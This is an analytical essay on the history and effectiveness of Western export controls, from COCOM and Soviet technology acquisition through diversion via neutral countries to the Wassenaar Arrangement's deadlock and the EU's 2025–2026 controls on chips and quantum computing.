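The timing also makes it harder to credit the machines with making Soviet submarines quieter. Two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the five-axis ones were running by late 1984. This left little time to make propellers, fit them and make the fleet quieter before the sale came to light in 1985. The Soviet Union was working on quieter submarines anyway. Wrubel cites a report that its newest attack submarines were 100 times quieter than older ones, and counts them among the advances the Soviet Union made by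 itself. Soviet agencies also acquired Western acoustic analysers for reducing submarine noise, so the machines weren't the only Western contribution.

Everyone who estimated the damage had something at stake. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls and money for anti-submarine research, while Japan, which disputed the American estimates, wanted to avoid sanctions. The machines very probably helped the Soviet Union make better propellers, but the public evidence does not establish how much quieter its submarines became as a result.

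### What the Soviet Union obtained

The most detailed figures come from documents that a KGB officer with the code name Farewell gave the West in 1981. The documents described how Moscow chose, paid for and used foreign technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense published many of the results in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

The paper describes two programmes. In the first, weapons designers asked for particular foreign documents or devices, usually to copy. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet arms production, approved the requests and passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors, with a budget of about half a billion roubles a year. In the second, the foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services used front companies and hired smugglers to buy equipment in larger quantities for factories.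 The second programme included more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Most of the paper's statistics are about the first programme.

| Commission programme | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Requests fully met, 1976–80 | More than 3,500 |
| Requests at least partly met each year | About one-third |
| Hardware acquired, 1976–80 | More than 30,000 pieces, about half of them used |
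| Documents acquired, 1976–80 | More than 400,000, about a fifth of them used |
| Military research projects that benefited, early 1980s | More than 5,000 a year |
| Research costs saved, 1976–80 | About 1.4 billion roubles |

By Soviet estimates, documents on the American F-18 fighter alone saved five years of work on radar. But most of the benefits were smaller. The Soviet Union skipped or significantly shortened stages of research in 27% of the projects, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), and in most of the others the Western material raised the technical level of work already under way.

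The figures passed through two organisations with reasons to make them large. The Pentagon conceded in its paper that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to enhance their own role, but considered these estimates conservative. The Pentagon was itself campaigning for stricter controls, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, used the paper to argue that the West was subsidising the Soviet military buildup. At the time his officials refused to say where the Soviet estimates came from. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) had already described the Soviet effort as massive and successful, but the CIA was part of the same government and belonged to the interagency committee that supplied intelligence for export control decisions. The academies' panels were more independent, although they relied on much of the same intelligence.

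Even if the figures are accurate, they are a poor measure of COCOM's failures. Export controls can't stop a spy from photographing a blueprint, and the Soviet and East European intelligence services were responsible for 60% to 70% of the requests that were fully met. About 70% of the items were under some form of control, according to the 1991 panel, but the total doesn't separate theft from illegal sales. The paper also treats the two-thirds of requests that went unmet each year as a sign that Western controls and security had some effect. That is plausible, but some of those requests may have been unrealistic.

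The 1991 National Academies panel found that Soviet acquisition efforts had not changed overall during the late 1980s, but the methods had. Stricter licensing, heavier penalties and the Toshiba case seemed to have reduced illegal sales by Western manufacturers, though nobody had exact numbers. By 1990 the Soviet Union was getting most of what it acquired through diversion and through legal purchases in countries outside COCOM.

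### Did the embargo preserve the Western lead?

According to American defence and intelligence estimates in the 1991 study, the United States was ahead in 13 of 20 militarily important technologies in 1986 and in 15 in 1990. The Soviet Union led in none in 1986 and in two in 1990, conventional warheads and armour materials. On average, Soviet technology was at least five to ten years behind in most key areas. The panel concluded that the Soviet acquisition effort had not reduced the West's lead. A few years earlier, the Office of the Secretary of Defense had claimed that the Soviet Union was narrowing the gap in nearly all key technologies, especially microelectronics. The later assessment seems more credible, because it was less useful to officials who wanted stricter controls. It covers technology rather than weapons in service, and the panel thought many Soviet weapons were effective despite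 the gap.

A lasting lead doesn't prove that COCOM preserved it, because Soviet industry was bad at using what it obtained. The Pentagon's paper attributes this to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy, and says the main difficulty was turning good science into products that factories could mass-produce. Soviet engineers copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept part of its model number. But as chips became more complex, copyists had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the production process, and by then Western firms had moved on. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee bidding against one another for the same IBM computer.

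Weak absorption can explain why controls worked, though it is sometimes used to argue that they were unnecessary. A factory that struggles to copy a machine needs to buy many of them, along with spare parts, training and regular visits from the maker's engineers, and these are difficult to smuggle. Kongsberg's contract included five years of service, which the company cut off in 1987. The embargo was probably more effective at denying the Soviet Union this ordinary commercial support than at denying it single samples. Galeev and Sastry conclude that COCOM "worked", but they also call its results mixed, despite conditions they consider close to ideal.

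The controls cost Western exporters sales. Cyril Bath lost an order that a French competitor had already filled, and the National Academies panel believed that controls on trade between Western countries were harming the American economy and Western security. The panel wanted a shorter list and freer trade among allies, but it still saw no alternative to COCOM for delaying Soviet access to the most important goods. The evidence supports this claim about delay better than the view that the embargo decided the technological race. Soviet industry would have lagged in any case, and no study cited here isolates how many of those five to ten years were due to the controls.

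## Did COCOM get neutral countries to cooperate?

COCOM's members persuaded several neutral countries to control strategic exports, but nobody measured whether less Western technology reached the Soviet bloc as a result. The European neutrals went furthest. By 1990 the United States offered Switzerland and Finland almost the same licensing terms as COCOM members, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Singapore and South Korea moved more slowly. Hong Kong, then a British colony, applied COCOM's rules but struggled to police its harbour.

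### How the goods got through

A smuggler had to convince a Western government that a controlled machine was going to a permitted buyer, and the easiest way was to set up a company to act as the buyer. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, which cover visits to 11 countries in early 1986, describe "techno-bandits" who set up companies in Sweden solely to re-export technology to the Soviet bloc. Sweden's large manufacturers were generally not involved. The National Academies' 1990 reports of the same title describe trading companies in Hong Kong that were often just post office boxes. These companies named false end users and moved the goods from place to place until nobody could account for them.

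Free ports made this easier. Traders in Hong Kong routinely split large consignments into smaller lots and sent them on around the Pacific. These re-exports legally required a licence. But goods that stayed on the same ship, or went into a bonded warehouse and back to that ship, counted as neither imports nor exports, and officials didn't examine them. Austrian customs officers were reluctant to seize anything in a bonded zone. They could act if goods were falsely labelled, but they told the National Academies delegation that they lacked the staff to find such shipments without a tip-off.

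Some routes ran through several countries. CIA director William Casey warned of "sophisticated international diversion operations", which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* describes as networks of front organisations posing as legitimate foreign buyers. A CIA cable reports an allegation from intelligence sources that a Japanese computer reached Robotron, an East German computer maker, through a West German company and a firm in Vienna, but the cable alone does not prove this.

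According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, most of the Western equipment and documents that Soviet intelligence collected in the five years to 1982 came through Western Europe and Japan. Those places include COCOM members as well as neutral countries, so this doesn't show how much the neutrals let through.

### The VAX computers of 1983

The best-known case involved VAX computers made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. They travelled halfway round the world by sea, via South Africa and Scandinavia, according to Tech Monitor. South Africa was a convenient place to start. The National Academies reported in 1987 that a COCOM subcommittee had reviewed some 20 non-members and listed South Africa among those that shared COCOM's aims but lacked adequate controls.

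The Swedish container ship *Elgaren* was due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours. The day before, American officials told West German officials that it was carrying contraband for the Soviet Union. When the ship docked, a Hamburg judge refused to issue a search warrant because the evidence was insufficient. Three appeal judges overruled him shortly before the ship was due to leave, and the authorities seized the contraband, a computer (TIME, *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*).

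In November 1983 Swedish officials stopped another American computer at the port of Helsingborg, one hour before it was due to leave for the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) reported that Sweden was still deciding whether it could return the equipment to the United States. The route suggests that this shipment belonged to the same operation. The following February, after Swedish customs had intercepted American computers coming from West Germany, police raided a garage outside Stockholm and seized stolen West German computer tapes. *News In Brief* (1984) reported that a Swedish newspaper claimed the tapes contained secrets about NATO's Tornado aircraft, but police sources would confirm only that they had seized some tapes.

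The US Defense Department got the VAXes seized in West Germany and traded them for a computer to track export licences. A sign in the new computer centre read, "This Center is dedicated to the KGB, which funded this project." The computer was an old IBM machine from the Air Force.

Even though West Germany was a COCOM member, the controls worked in Hamburg only because American officials knew which ship to search and a court reversed its decision within hours. Controls were even weaker in neutral ports. A neutral government had no obligation to stop goods that had already left their country of origin, and the exporting state could often only ask it to delay them while somebody looked for a legal reason to hold them. Sweden had introduced checks on sensitive American computers in 1982, but these began when someone imported a computer into Sweden, so they probably did little to stop computers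 in a container that was only passing through.

### Certificates, re-export licences and rewards

COCOM's standard safeguard was a pair of documents, the import certificate and the delivery verification. Suppose an Austrian company wanted to buy a controlled American computer. It would ask the Austrian government for an import certificate, which usually included a pledge not to re-export the computer to a prohibited country. The American seller would submit the certificate with its licence application. Once the computer arrived, the Austrian authorities would confirm this by issuing a delivery verification.

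Neither document could stop the buyer from selling the computer a month later. To prevent resale, Austria needed its own export controls and officials to enforce them. COCOM members also requested the documents from only a handful of non-members. The National Academies name Austria and Hong Kong as non-members that used the procedure. Even in Hong Kong, the documentation could end, because officials said they had no authority to demand an import certificate from the next country if it was a permitted destination.

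The United States required re-export licences in neutral countries too. Companies in Asia complained that a $2 American chip could bring a $20,000 machine under American export controls. By 1990 the rules exempted products with less than 25% American content. One company told the 1986 delegation that its European operations had applied for 625 re-export licences in 1985 and usually waited three or four weeks for an answer. But the National Academies found that foreign-owned firms, even in COCOM countries, often ignored the requirement when the American content was small.

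Re-export licences gave Washington some influence over neutral countries, but they also encouraged companies to stop buying American parts. Swedish firms said they obeyed the rules because the American market was too important to lose, and that they were trying to design American components out of their products. A smuggler in Singapore could also avoid the licences by choosing a Japanese or European machine.

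In the mid-1980s COCOM's members tried to get third countries to run controls of their own. They divided about 30 countries among themselves and set out to negotiate an agreement with each. By 1990 COCOM was asking for five things:

- import certificates and delivery verifications that members could accept
- control of re-exports of listed goods from COCOM countries
- control of the country's own exports of listed goods
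- help with checks on customers before licensing and after delivery
- help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones

The second and third conditions correspond to diversion and replacement supply, respectively. The neutrals found it much easier to agree to control re-exports than to control their own products. In 1987 the National Academies reported that the agreements with the European neutrals left most of those countries' own products uncontrolled.

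In return, section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act offered cooperating countries licensing terms similar to those for COCOM members. American officials granted these in stages as each country put its controls into practice. The nine benefits included a decision on licence applications within 15 days, or 30 if the government asked for an extension. The 1991 panel thought only four were worth much. One of these, a general licence for trade among COCOM members, was not open to any non-member.

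Most other COCOM members could not reward cooperation by lifting restrictions, because they rarely restricted sales of listed goods to third countries. The National Academies also concluded that there was "no real penalty for noncooperation". American officials could delay licences for a country that refused to sign, but this could hurt American exporters more than the country. A business source told the 1986 delegation that delays imposed on India before it signed had cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The same source said that a company from Norway, a COCOM member, had used the opportunity to capture a large share of India's computer market.

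### Seven responses

The count of benefits below uses the dates that the National Academies published from US Commerce Department records.

| Place | Offer or pressure | Main change | US benefits by late 1990, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Easier US licences | Tighter licensing and enforcement | 8 |
| Finland | Easier US licences | Enough to satisfy American officials | 8 |
| Austria | Easier US licences | A 1984 law that copied the exporting country's restrictions | 4, with more expected |
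| Sweden | Easier US licences, and Soviet criticism for cooperating | End-use certificates and yearly inspections from 1982 | 3 |
| Singapore | US pressure to sign an agreement | Import certificates that companies rarely requested | 2 |
| South Korea | Easier US licences and the prospect of recognition as an advanced country | An agreement signed in 1987 and ratified in 1989 | None, with two planned |
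| Hong Kong | British rule | COCOM's list in local law, then more enforcement | Not on the list of recipients |

Switzerland had limited strategic exports to the Soviet bloc since 1951 under the Hotz-Linder agreement, an informal understanding with the United States. In 1990 Swiss officials repeated that a neutral state couldn't join COCOM. They admitted past diversions but said stricter controls had since made another one unlikely. The government had processed 20,000 licence applications in 1989, fewer than 2,000 of them for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. When an export contained foreign goods, Switzerland gave copies of the licence to any government that asked, most often the United States. This allowed other countries to check for themselves, which is better evidence of cooperation than the officials' confidence.

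Austria sold 35% of its national product abroad and told the 1986 delegation that trade was a right. It could not adopt COCOM's lists outright without compromising its neutrality, so its law applied whatever restrictions the country of origin had placed on a shipment. This was politically clever, but it left Austria with the same gaps as other countries' rules. Since only the United States required re-export licences, a West German machine could presumably leave Austria more easily than an American one.

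Publicity about cases such as the VAX computers changed attitudes in Sweden. The government already checked the premises of companies importing sensitive American computers, both before they received a licence and every 12 months afterwards. It now announced further rules to stop smugglers from using Sweden, and consulted Austria and Switzerland to keep the three countries' policies roughly in line. All three benefits Sweden received from the United States date from July 1987, and it had received no others by late 1990.

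Finland did much better, receiving eight benefits between August 1987 and July 1989. These show that American officials approved of Finland's controls, but not how often Finnish customs officers physically inspected shipments.

Singapore was the hardest case. About 400 ships a month used its port, about 40 of them from the Soviet bloc, and the government controlled only exports of munitions and explosives. Its officials claimed to have a certificate system that could track goods through the port. The National Academies delegation kept asking about it and concluded that it was "largely mythical". Many American companies there had never heard of the certificates. The United States didn't make much effort there either, since the customs attaché responsible for Singapore worked in Bangkok and also covered Malaysia and Thailand.

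During the visit a Singapore newspaper published a list of objections to Washington's proposed agreement. The draft offered no rewards and covered goods that Singapore was just starting to make, which buyers could get elsewhere without a licence. It also demanded more policing than Singapore had the staff or legal powers to provide, and it went further than an agreement with India that covered only American technology. Washington granted Singapore two minor benefits in October 1987, so some of these differences must have narrowed, but that alone doesn't prove that officials had begun to inspect cargo.

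South Korea had a strong reason to keep military technology from communist states, because it feared the technology would reach North Korea. Even so, in 1986 it had no controls on dual-use exports. Officials said Korea made nothing sensitive, although its factories were producing memory chips and computers close to COCOM's limits. In 1990 Korean officials said they would rather join COCOM than sign a separate deal with Washington. Membership would bring prestige and a chance to argue for looser controls on Korean products and to have North Korea added to the list of prohibited destinations. The National Academies delegation found thorough plans for export controls in both Korea and Taiwan, but often little evidence that anyone was carrying them out.

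Hong Kong increased its enforcement of export controls. In 1986 its customs service had 14 full-time investigators, and another 300 officers made spot checks part-time. By 1990 officials reported 300 officers checking shipments and another 200 working on prosecutions. Hong Kong issued 290,000 export licences in 1988, and officials brought 103 prosecutions between 1985 and 1989. Only two of these ended in prison sentences, and a convicted company could go on exporting.

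### Did diversion fall or move elsewhere?

Europeans told the 1986 delegation that Switzerland, Austria and Sweden were no longer as much of a problem as Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. If they were right, controls in Europe may have pushed smugglers towards Asia. But Asian countries were also trading more and making more advanced goods, so their share of the problem would have grown even if European smuggling had stayed the same.

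Asian officials usually blamed other places for letting strategic goods through. In 1986 the Japanese and Koreans pointed to Hong Kong and Singapore, people in Hong Kong pointed to Singapore and Indonesia, and Singaporeans pointed to India. In 1990 every country still claimed that it followed strict rules and that its neighbours let large quantities through. The 1986 delegation thought it reasonable to conclude that smugglers could use Singapore and, to a lesser extent, Hong Kong with almost no risk. But it admitted that it had "little basis" for judging how much they shipped or for comparing Asia with Europe.

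Exporting and importing governments didn't always want to know whether goods were being re-exported. Japan issued about 30,000 licences a year for exports to South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, roughly 40% of all the licences it issued. Its officials told the 1990 delegation that they hoped none of these goods would be re-exported, and that they would prefer not to sign agreements with those governments.

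Macao provides the clearest sign that goods changed route. A high percentage of Hong Kong's prosecutions involved computers bound for Macao, a Portuguese territory a short boat trip away. Although Portugal was a COCOM member, Macao had no export controls and an open border with China. Smugglers may have turned to Macao because Hong Kong had become riskier, or Hong Kong's officers may have checked that route most closely. The goods were going to China, so this is little evidence about supplies to the Soviet Union.

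Attempts to supply the Soviet bloc continued after the neutrals began to cooperate. In December 1988 American customs officers arrested a man in Miami for allegedly trying to ship a $1.1 million VAX 8800 computer to Bulgaria. Their investigation covered eight foreign countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Cases like this can't show whether cooperation reduced smuggling, because an arrest can mean that smuggling is common or that enforcement has improved.

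The 1991 panel found that the Soviet Union had shifted towards diversion and legal purchases outside COCOM, which is also consistent with goods taking a different route. But if the total was shrinking, a larger share through third countries could still mean fewer goods. Even a complete change of method might have left the Soviet Union worse off. Air & Space Forces Magazine predicted that tighter controls would force it to rely more on spies, who normally brought back less useful material than smugglers of working equipment.

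Meanwhile, some buyers no longer needed smugglers. In every Asian country they visited in 1986, the panel's delegations could buy computers and electronics over the counter that were at least as advanced as some on COCOM's list. Some of these products came from COCOM countries, while others were local copies or unbranded. By 1990, street-corner shops in Hong Kong sold controlled parts for 386 personal computers. American businesspeople in Germany said that year that more and more listed equipment from non-COCOM countries was appearing in Eastern Europe.

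Measuring the effect of cooperation would have required counts of the controlled machines that reached the Soviet bloc by each route, before and after the neutral countries changed their rules. Neither National Academies panel published such figures. There was also very little time to observe a difference, because Finland and Switzerland received their last benefits in July 1989 and COCOM agreed in June 1990 to replace its industrial list with a shorter one.

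By then the distinction between target and third countries was also changing. In 1990 a British official told the National Academies delegation that any East European promise not to pass technology to the Soviet Union was suspect and probably worthless. A year later Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary had signed agreements with Western countries to prevent such transfers, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), and COCOM was relaxing its controls on all three.

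## What changed when Wassenaar left each decision to national governments?

The Wassenaar Arrangement kept COCOM's common list but dropped the veto that let one member stop another's sale. Many countries outside the arrangement now copy its list. In 2002, American auditors found little evidence that the arrangement changed what members exported. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have failed to agree on controls for several new technologies.

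COCOM's members decided in November 1993 to disband it, and from January 1994 each government made its own licensing decisions. According to Grimmett, a dispute over Russia then delayed the talks on a replacement. The United States opposed Russian participation while Moscow was selling weapons to Iran, but other COCOM members refused to start without Russia. The dispute ended in June 1995, when Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. Russia, which COCOM had been set up to restrict, therefore became a founding member of Wassenaar.

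The United States also wanted to aim the new controls at Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Most of the others preferred a general goal, with each government choosing its own targets. Under the founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011), the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and related technology, mainly by telling one another what they sell and refuse to sell. They make every decision by consensus, including whether to admit new members. Grimmett found no participant that wanted controls as strong as COCOM's, or as much American dominance as there had been in COCOM.

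### When one member refuses and another approves

Canada might refuse to let a firm sell a listed sonar to a trading company in a country outside the arrangement, and the company might then order a similar one from Italy. The part of the list that covers the sonar determines what Italy learns about the refusal.

| Duty to other members | Ordinary listed item | Sensitive or very sensitive item |
|---|---|---|
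| Report a refusal | In combined figures, twice a year | Individually, within 60 days |
| Name the buyer in that report | Not among the suggested contents | Yes, with the stated use |
| Report approved sales | No | In combined figures, twice a year |
| Report an approval after another member's refusal | No | Within 60 days |

If the sonar is a sensitive item, Canada should notify the other members within 30 days and must do so within 60. An Italian official who reads the notice can ask Canada for its reasons and still approve the sale. If Canada takes the full 60 days, Italy approves the sale the next day, and Italy then takes its own 60 days to report it, Canada learns of the sale about four months after its refusal. Italy might also approve the order in the first few weeks, before it has heard from Canada at all. (Two EU governments would have had to consult each other first.)

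If the sonar is an ordinary listed item, Italy may never find out that Canada refused the same buyer. Canada's report would give only the destination, the type of item, the quantity and the reason, and Italy would have no duty to report its approval. The Canadian firm would lose the sale, and the buyer would be delayed only by the time needed to place a second order. A government that expects this has less reason to refuse.

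These duties also apply only to sales to countries outside the arrangement. Turkey and Russia are both members, so if Canada refuses a buyer in either country because it suspects the buyer will re-export the sonar, it doesn't have to tell anyone.

The United States tried to tighten these rules in December 1999 by proposing reports on individual exports of all listed items, extensive reporting before export, and a "no undercut" rule that would have banned members from making a sale that another had refused. Grimmett writes that Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the proposals. American officials had already acknowledged, however, that no other member wanted to report sales in advance.

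### Advice on re-export and transit

Members have also published guidance on how to run their controls. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the arrangement's secretariat, counted 25 best practices, guidelines and procedures, all free for non-members to use.

The paper on re-export, adopted in 2011, applies to weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles. It advises exporting governments to include, case by case, a clause requiring the buyer to get their permission before re-exporting. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2018 collection has no equivalent paper for dual-use goods. For the most sensitive dual-use items, a separate paper lists three conditions that a member may attach to a licence: an import certificate or end-user statement, a promise not to re-export without permission, and confirmation of delivery from the receiving government. COCOM's members had treated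 confirmation of delivery as a standard safeguard.

The 2015 paper on transit covers more goods. Besides inspection powers and training, it advises members to require permits, where appropriate, for listed goods that pass through their territory, and for unlisted goods when reliable information indicates a prohibited military or terrorist use. It also recommends that customs officers receive cargo manifests before goods arrive, so that they have time to stop suspicious shipments. But the paper describes these measures as tools that members "may choose to adopt", and many transit hubs are not members.

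A 2003 statement on unlisted goods has firmer wording. Members "will take appropriate measures" to require authorisation when the authorities have told an exporter that its goods may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Each member still decides what counts as military use. The arrangement cannot penalise a member that ignores any of these papers.

### Does membership change what states export?

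The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits US government programmes for Congress, reviewed the arrangement twice in 2002. One review, *Export Controls* (2002), covered chipmaking equipment for China. GAO staff interviewed more than 170 people and visited factories in China. They concluded that the arrangement had not affected China's ability to buy the equipment, because the United States was the only one of the 33 members at the time that was concerned about these purchases. Members shared no information about exports of 97% of the electronics items on the list, and considered only one type of chipmaking equipment sensitive enough for closer reporting.

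The GAO estimated that Chinese chipmaking was seven to ten years behind American chipmaking in 1986 and two years behind or less by 2002. The end of COCOM can't explain all of this progress, because COCOM's controls also covered China and lasted for the first eight of those years. The United States also sold China chipmaking equipment, approving most licence applications even though officials said they aimed to keep China two generations behind the best commercial technology. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State disputed that this was ever official policy. Since 1987, the US government had not analysed whether China could buy the equipment elsewhere.

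Six months later, the GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) compared all four export control groups. About half of Wassenaar's members had reported their refusals late, and some members of the four groups took as long as a year to write agreed changes into national law. Members also applied the same controls differently, such as those on powerful computers. The United States had failed to tell the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, about any of its 27 refusals.

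Late reports look more like neglect than cheating. A government gains little by hiding a sale it has refused, and the United States had pushed for more reporting. These lapses therefore fit the explanation of Chayes and Chayes, who blame weak administration for most breaches. The sales of chipmaking equipment better fit the explanation of Downs and colleagues, since members kept their promises easily because they had promised so little about China.

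The GAO did report some successes. Experts credited the Australia Group with making chemical weapons more expensive to acquire, and the missile group with helping to stop or delay programmes in Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. The GAO's summary gives no comparable example for Wassenaar, only a share of the credit for setting international standards. The GAO also warned that governments had used other policies at the same time, so the results could not be attributed to the groups alone. The American government had no agreed criteria for judging whether the groups worked. The State Department replied that the review had revealed no shortcomings that mattered for non-proliferation.

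Both reviews are more than 20 years old. A better test would compare what states licensed before and after they joined. Nine states joined between 2002 and 2025, including India, Mexico and South Africa, but neither the GAO nor the more recent accounts cited below make that comparison. It would be hard to make because members keep their reports to one another confidential. A candidate may also change its practice years before it joins, because the founding text makes effective export controls a factor in admission.

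Comparing members with non-members would also understate the arrangement's effect if its list influences exports from non-members that use it. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. But adopting a list doesn't prove that a government refuses sales, since the controls in Korea and Taiwan in the 1980s existed only on paper.

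### The deadlock over new technologies

CSIS estimates that adding a technology to the list could take up to three years even without a determined opponent, because all 42 members must agree and the plenary meets only once a year. Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, writes that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, also blames a Russian veto for the failure to agree on several additions in 2025.

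Outsiders can't check who objected to what, because the discussions are confidential. The accounts that blame Russia come from Western researchers, lawyers and officials, and the arrangement's public statements don't mention a veto. But Russia had an obvious motive. The EU's ban on selling dual-use goods to Russia covers items on the EU's own control list, which is based largely on the lists that Wassenaar and the other groups adopt. So any item that Russia agreed to add to the Wassenaar lists would normally have become another that European firms couldn't sell it. CSIS also reports that Russia wants to ensure that the arrangement is "not directed against it".

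Members still did some work on the control lists. The 2022 plenary was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) both announced updated lists.

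At their plenary on 3–4 December 2025, members revised the entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. They also updated their guidance for companies and reviewed membership applications, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement doesn't mention quantum computers or advanced chips.

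Many of the changes members can still agree on loosen controls. The EU's 2026 list incorporates the latest decisions of the international groups. According to the legal publication National Law Review (2026), the general power limit for one common type of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. Looser limits aren't necessarily a failure, since officials had complained that COCOM's list was too long to police. Groups that decide by consensus, as Wassenaar does, can also tighten controls. One of them, the Australia Group, extended its controls on machines that build DNA by lowering the threshold from chains of more than 1,500 bases to chains of more than 500.

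The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's 30th year. No outcome was public as of 4 December.

### Parallel lists

Some members responded to the deadlock with plurilateral controls, which willing states adopt in parallel without the full arrangement's consensus. France imposed national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. The United Kingdom followed in March and Canada in June. By early October, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway had also introduced or expanded controls. Japan described its measures as a supplement to Wassenaar, while Norway stressed that such controls would work only if as many countries as possible adopted the same ones.

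On 6 September 2024 BIS expanded American controls on quantum computing, chipmaking equipment and other technologies, and added a licence exception to reward countries that did the same. Exporters can send an item to a country without applying for a licence each time if that country's controls on the item are equivalent to the American ones. When CSIS wrote its analysis, the exception covered 24 technologies, and 11 countries (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe) were eligible for at least some of them.

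The exception resembles the easier licensing terms Washington offered neutral countries in the 1980s, but it probably did less to persuade anyone. France, the United Kingdom and Canada had acted months before BIS announced it, although they may have known it was coming. Its main effect may be to reduce paperwork for trade between countries that already agreed. It offers little to a transit hub whose traders profit from reselling goods to a country under controls.

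National lists caused a problem within the EU, where goods move freely between member states. A company could move a machine from a member state that controlled its export to one that didn't, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned of this loophole and called for a uniform list.

The Commission could not write that list itself, because it can add only what member states have already accepted internationally, and Wassenaar had adopted no commitment on these technologies. In January 2024 the Commission proposed that member states confirm among themselves that they accepted the controls held up by the deadlock. It would then treat their confirmation as the necessary commitment. Member states gave that confirmation on 23 May 2025. The update later that year introduced a "500 series" of entries that apply only in the EU, covering quantum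 computers, very powerful chips and other items.

Officials still describe these as commitments that member states accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", in the words of The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, though the arrangement as a whole never adopted them. The result is stricter than anything agreed in Vienna because EU law binds every member state, including Cyprus, which doesn't belong to Wassenaar. Norway is outside the EU but keeps its list in line with the EU's, so Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) expected it to copy the next update too.

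### The EU's chip thresholds

Member states accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026. The Commission turned them into Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November. The regulation extends the controls on chips and adds several kinds of chipmaking equipment, including tools for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns.

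The EU measures a chip's peak computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), as the United States does. The 2025 update had already controlled chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The new rule adds chips designed for data centres with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors. These invented chips show how the two rules work together:

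| TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Designed for data centres? | Licence needed under these rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1,400 | 5.0 | No | Yes |
| 3,000 | 500 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3,000 | 600 | 5.0 | Yes | No |
| 3,000 | 500 | 6.0 | No | No |
| 1,500 | 200 | 7.5 | Yes | No |

The density test makes it harder to escape the controls by designing a chip just below the main limit. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,900 needs a licence unless its area is more than about 997 square millimetres, which is a lot of silicon for that much computing power. A buyer could still combine many chips that each have a TPP below 1,600, but the system would take up more space, use more electricity and run more slowly.

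Complete computers and circuit boards that contain the controlled chips also need a licence. Because the EU's ban on sales to Russia refers to the same list, the additions automatically became illegal to sell there on 20 November. For other destinations, national authorities still decide on each application. The EU and its partners now control more of the same goods, but one country can still approve a sale that another has refused, except where the EU's consultation rules apply. No public figures show how many sales the parallel lists have stopped, and the latest EU controls have been in force for only a few weeks.

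### Expelling Russia or starting again

Some officials and researchers want to go further and form a "Wassenaar minus one", either by removing Russia or by continuing without it. The arrangement has no procedure for expulsion, and CSIS notes that expelling a member would need the consent of every member, including Russia. Trying to expel Russia could also drive away members that don't want to take sides.

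Transparency is an argument both for and against keeping Russia in Wassenaar. If Russia left, it would no longer have to report its arms deliveries and sensitive exports to the other members, though they can't easily verify what it reports now. As a member, Russia is entitled to see notices of the exports its partners refuse, which include the buyer's name for sensitive items. A Russian agency trying to buy such goods through a hub could use these notices to learn which trading companies Western officials already suspect. Governments may leave sensitive intelligence out of the voluntary part of the exchange, but the founding text requires them to report their refusals.

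The most ambitious proposals would restore something like COCOM. Olena Tregub of the Ukrainian group NAKO and Marc DeVore of the University of St Andrews argue for this in an essay summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow*. They blame the present system's failures on the lack of a central organisation, weak penalties for careless companies and little accountability for countries that help others evade controls. Their main evidence is the large number of Western components in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. But finding a component in a missile doesn't show that it was on Wassenaar's list, or that any member would have vetoed its sale. COCOM's record also supports their case less than they suggest, because Soviet industry was bad at using the technology it obtained.

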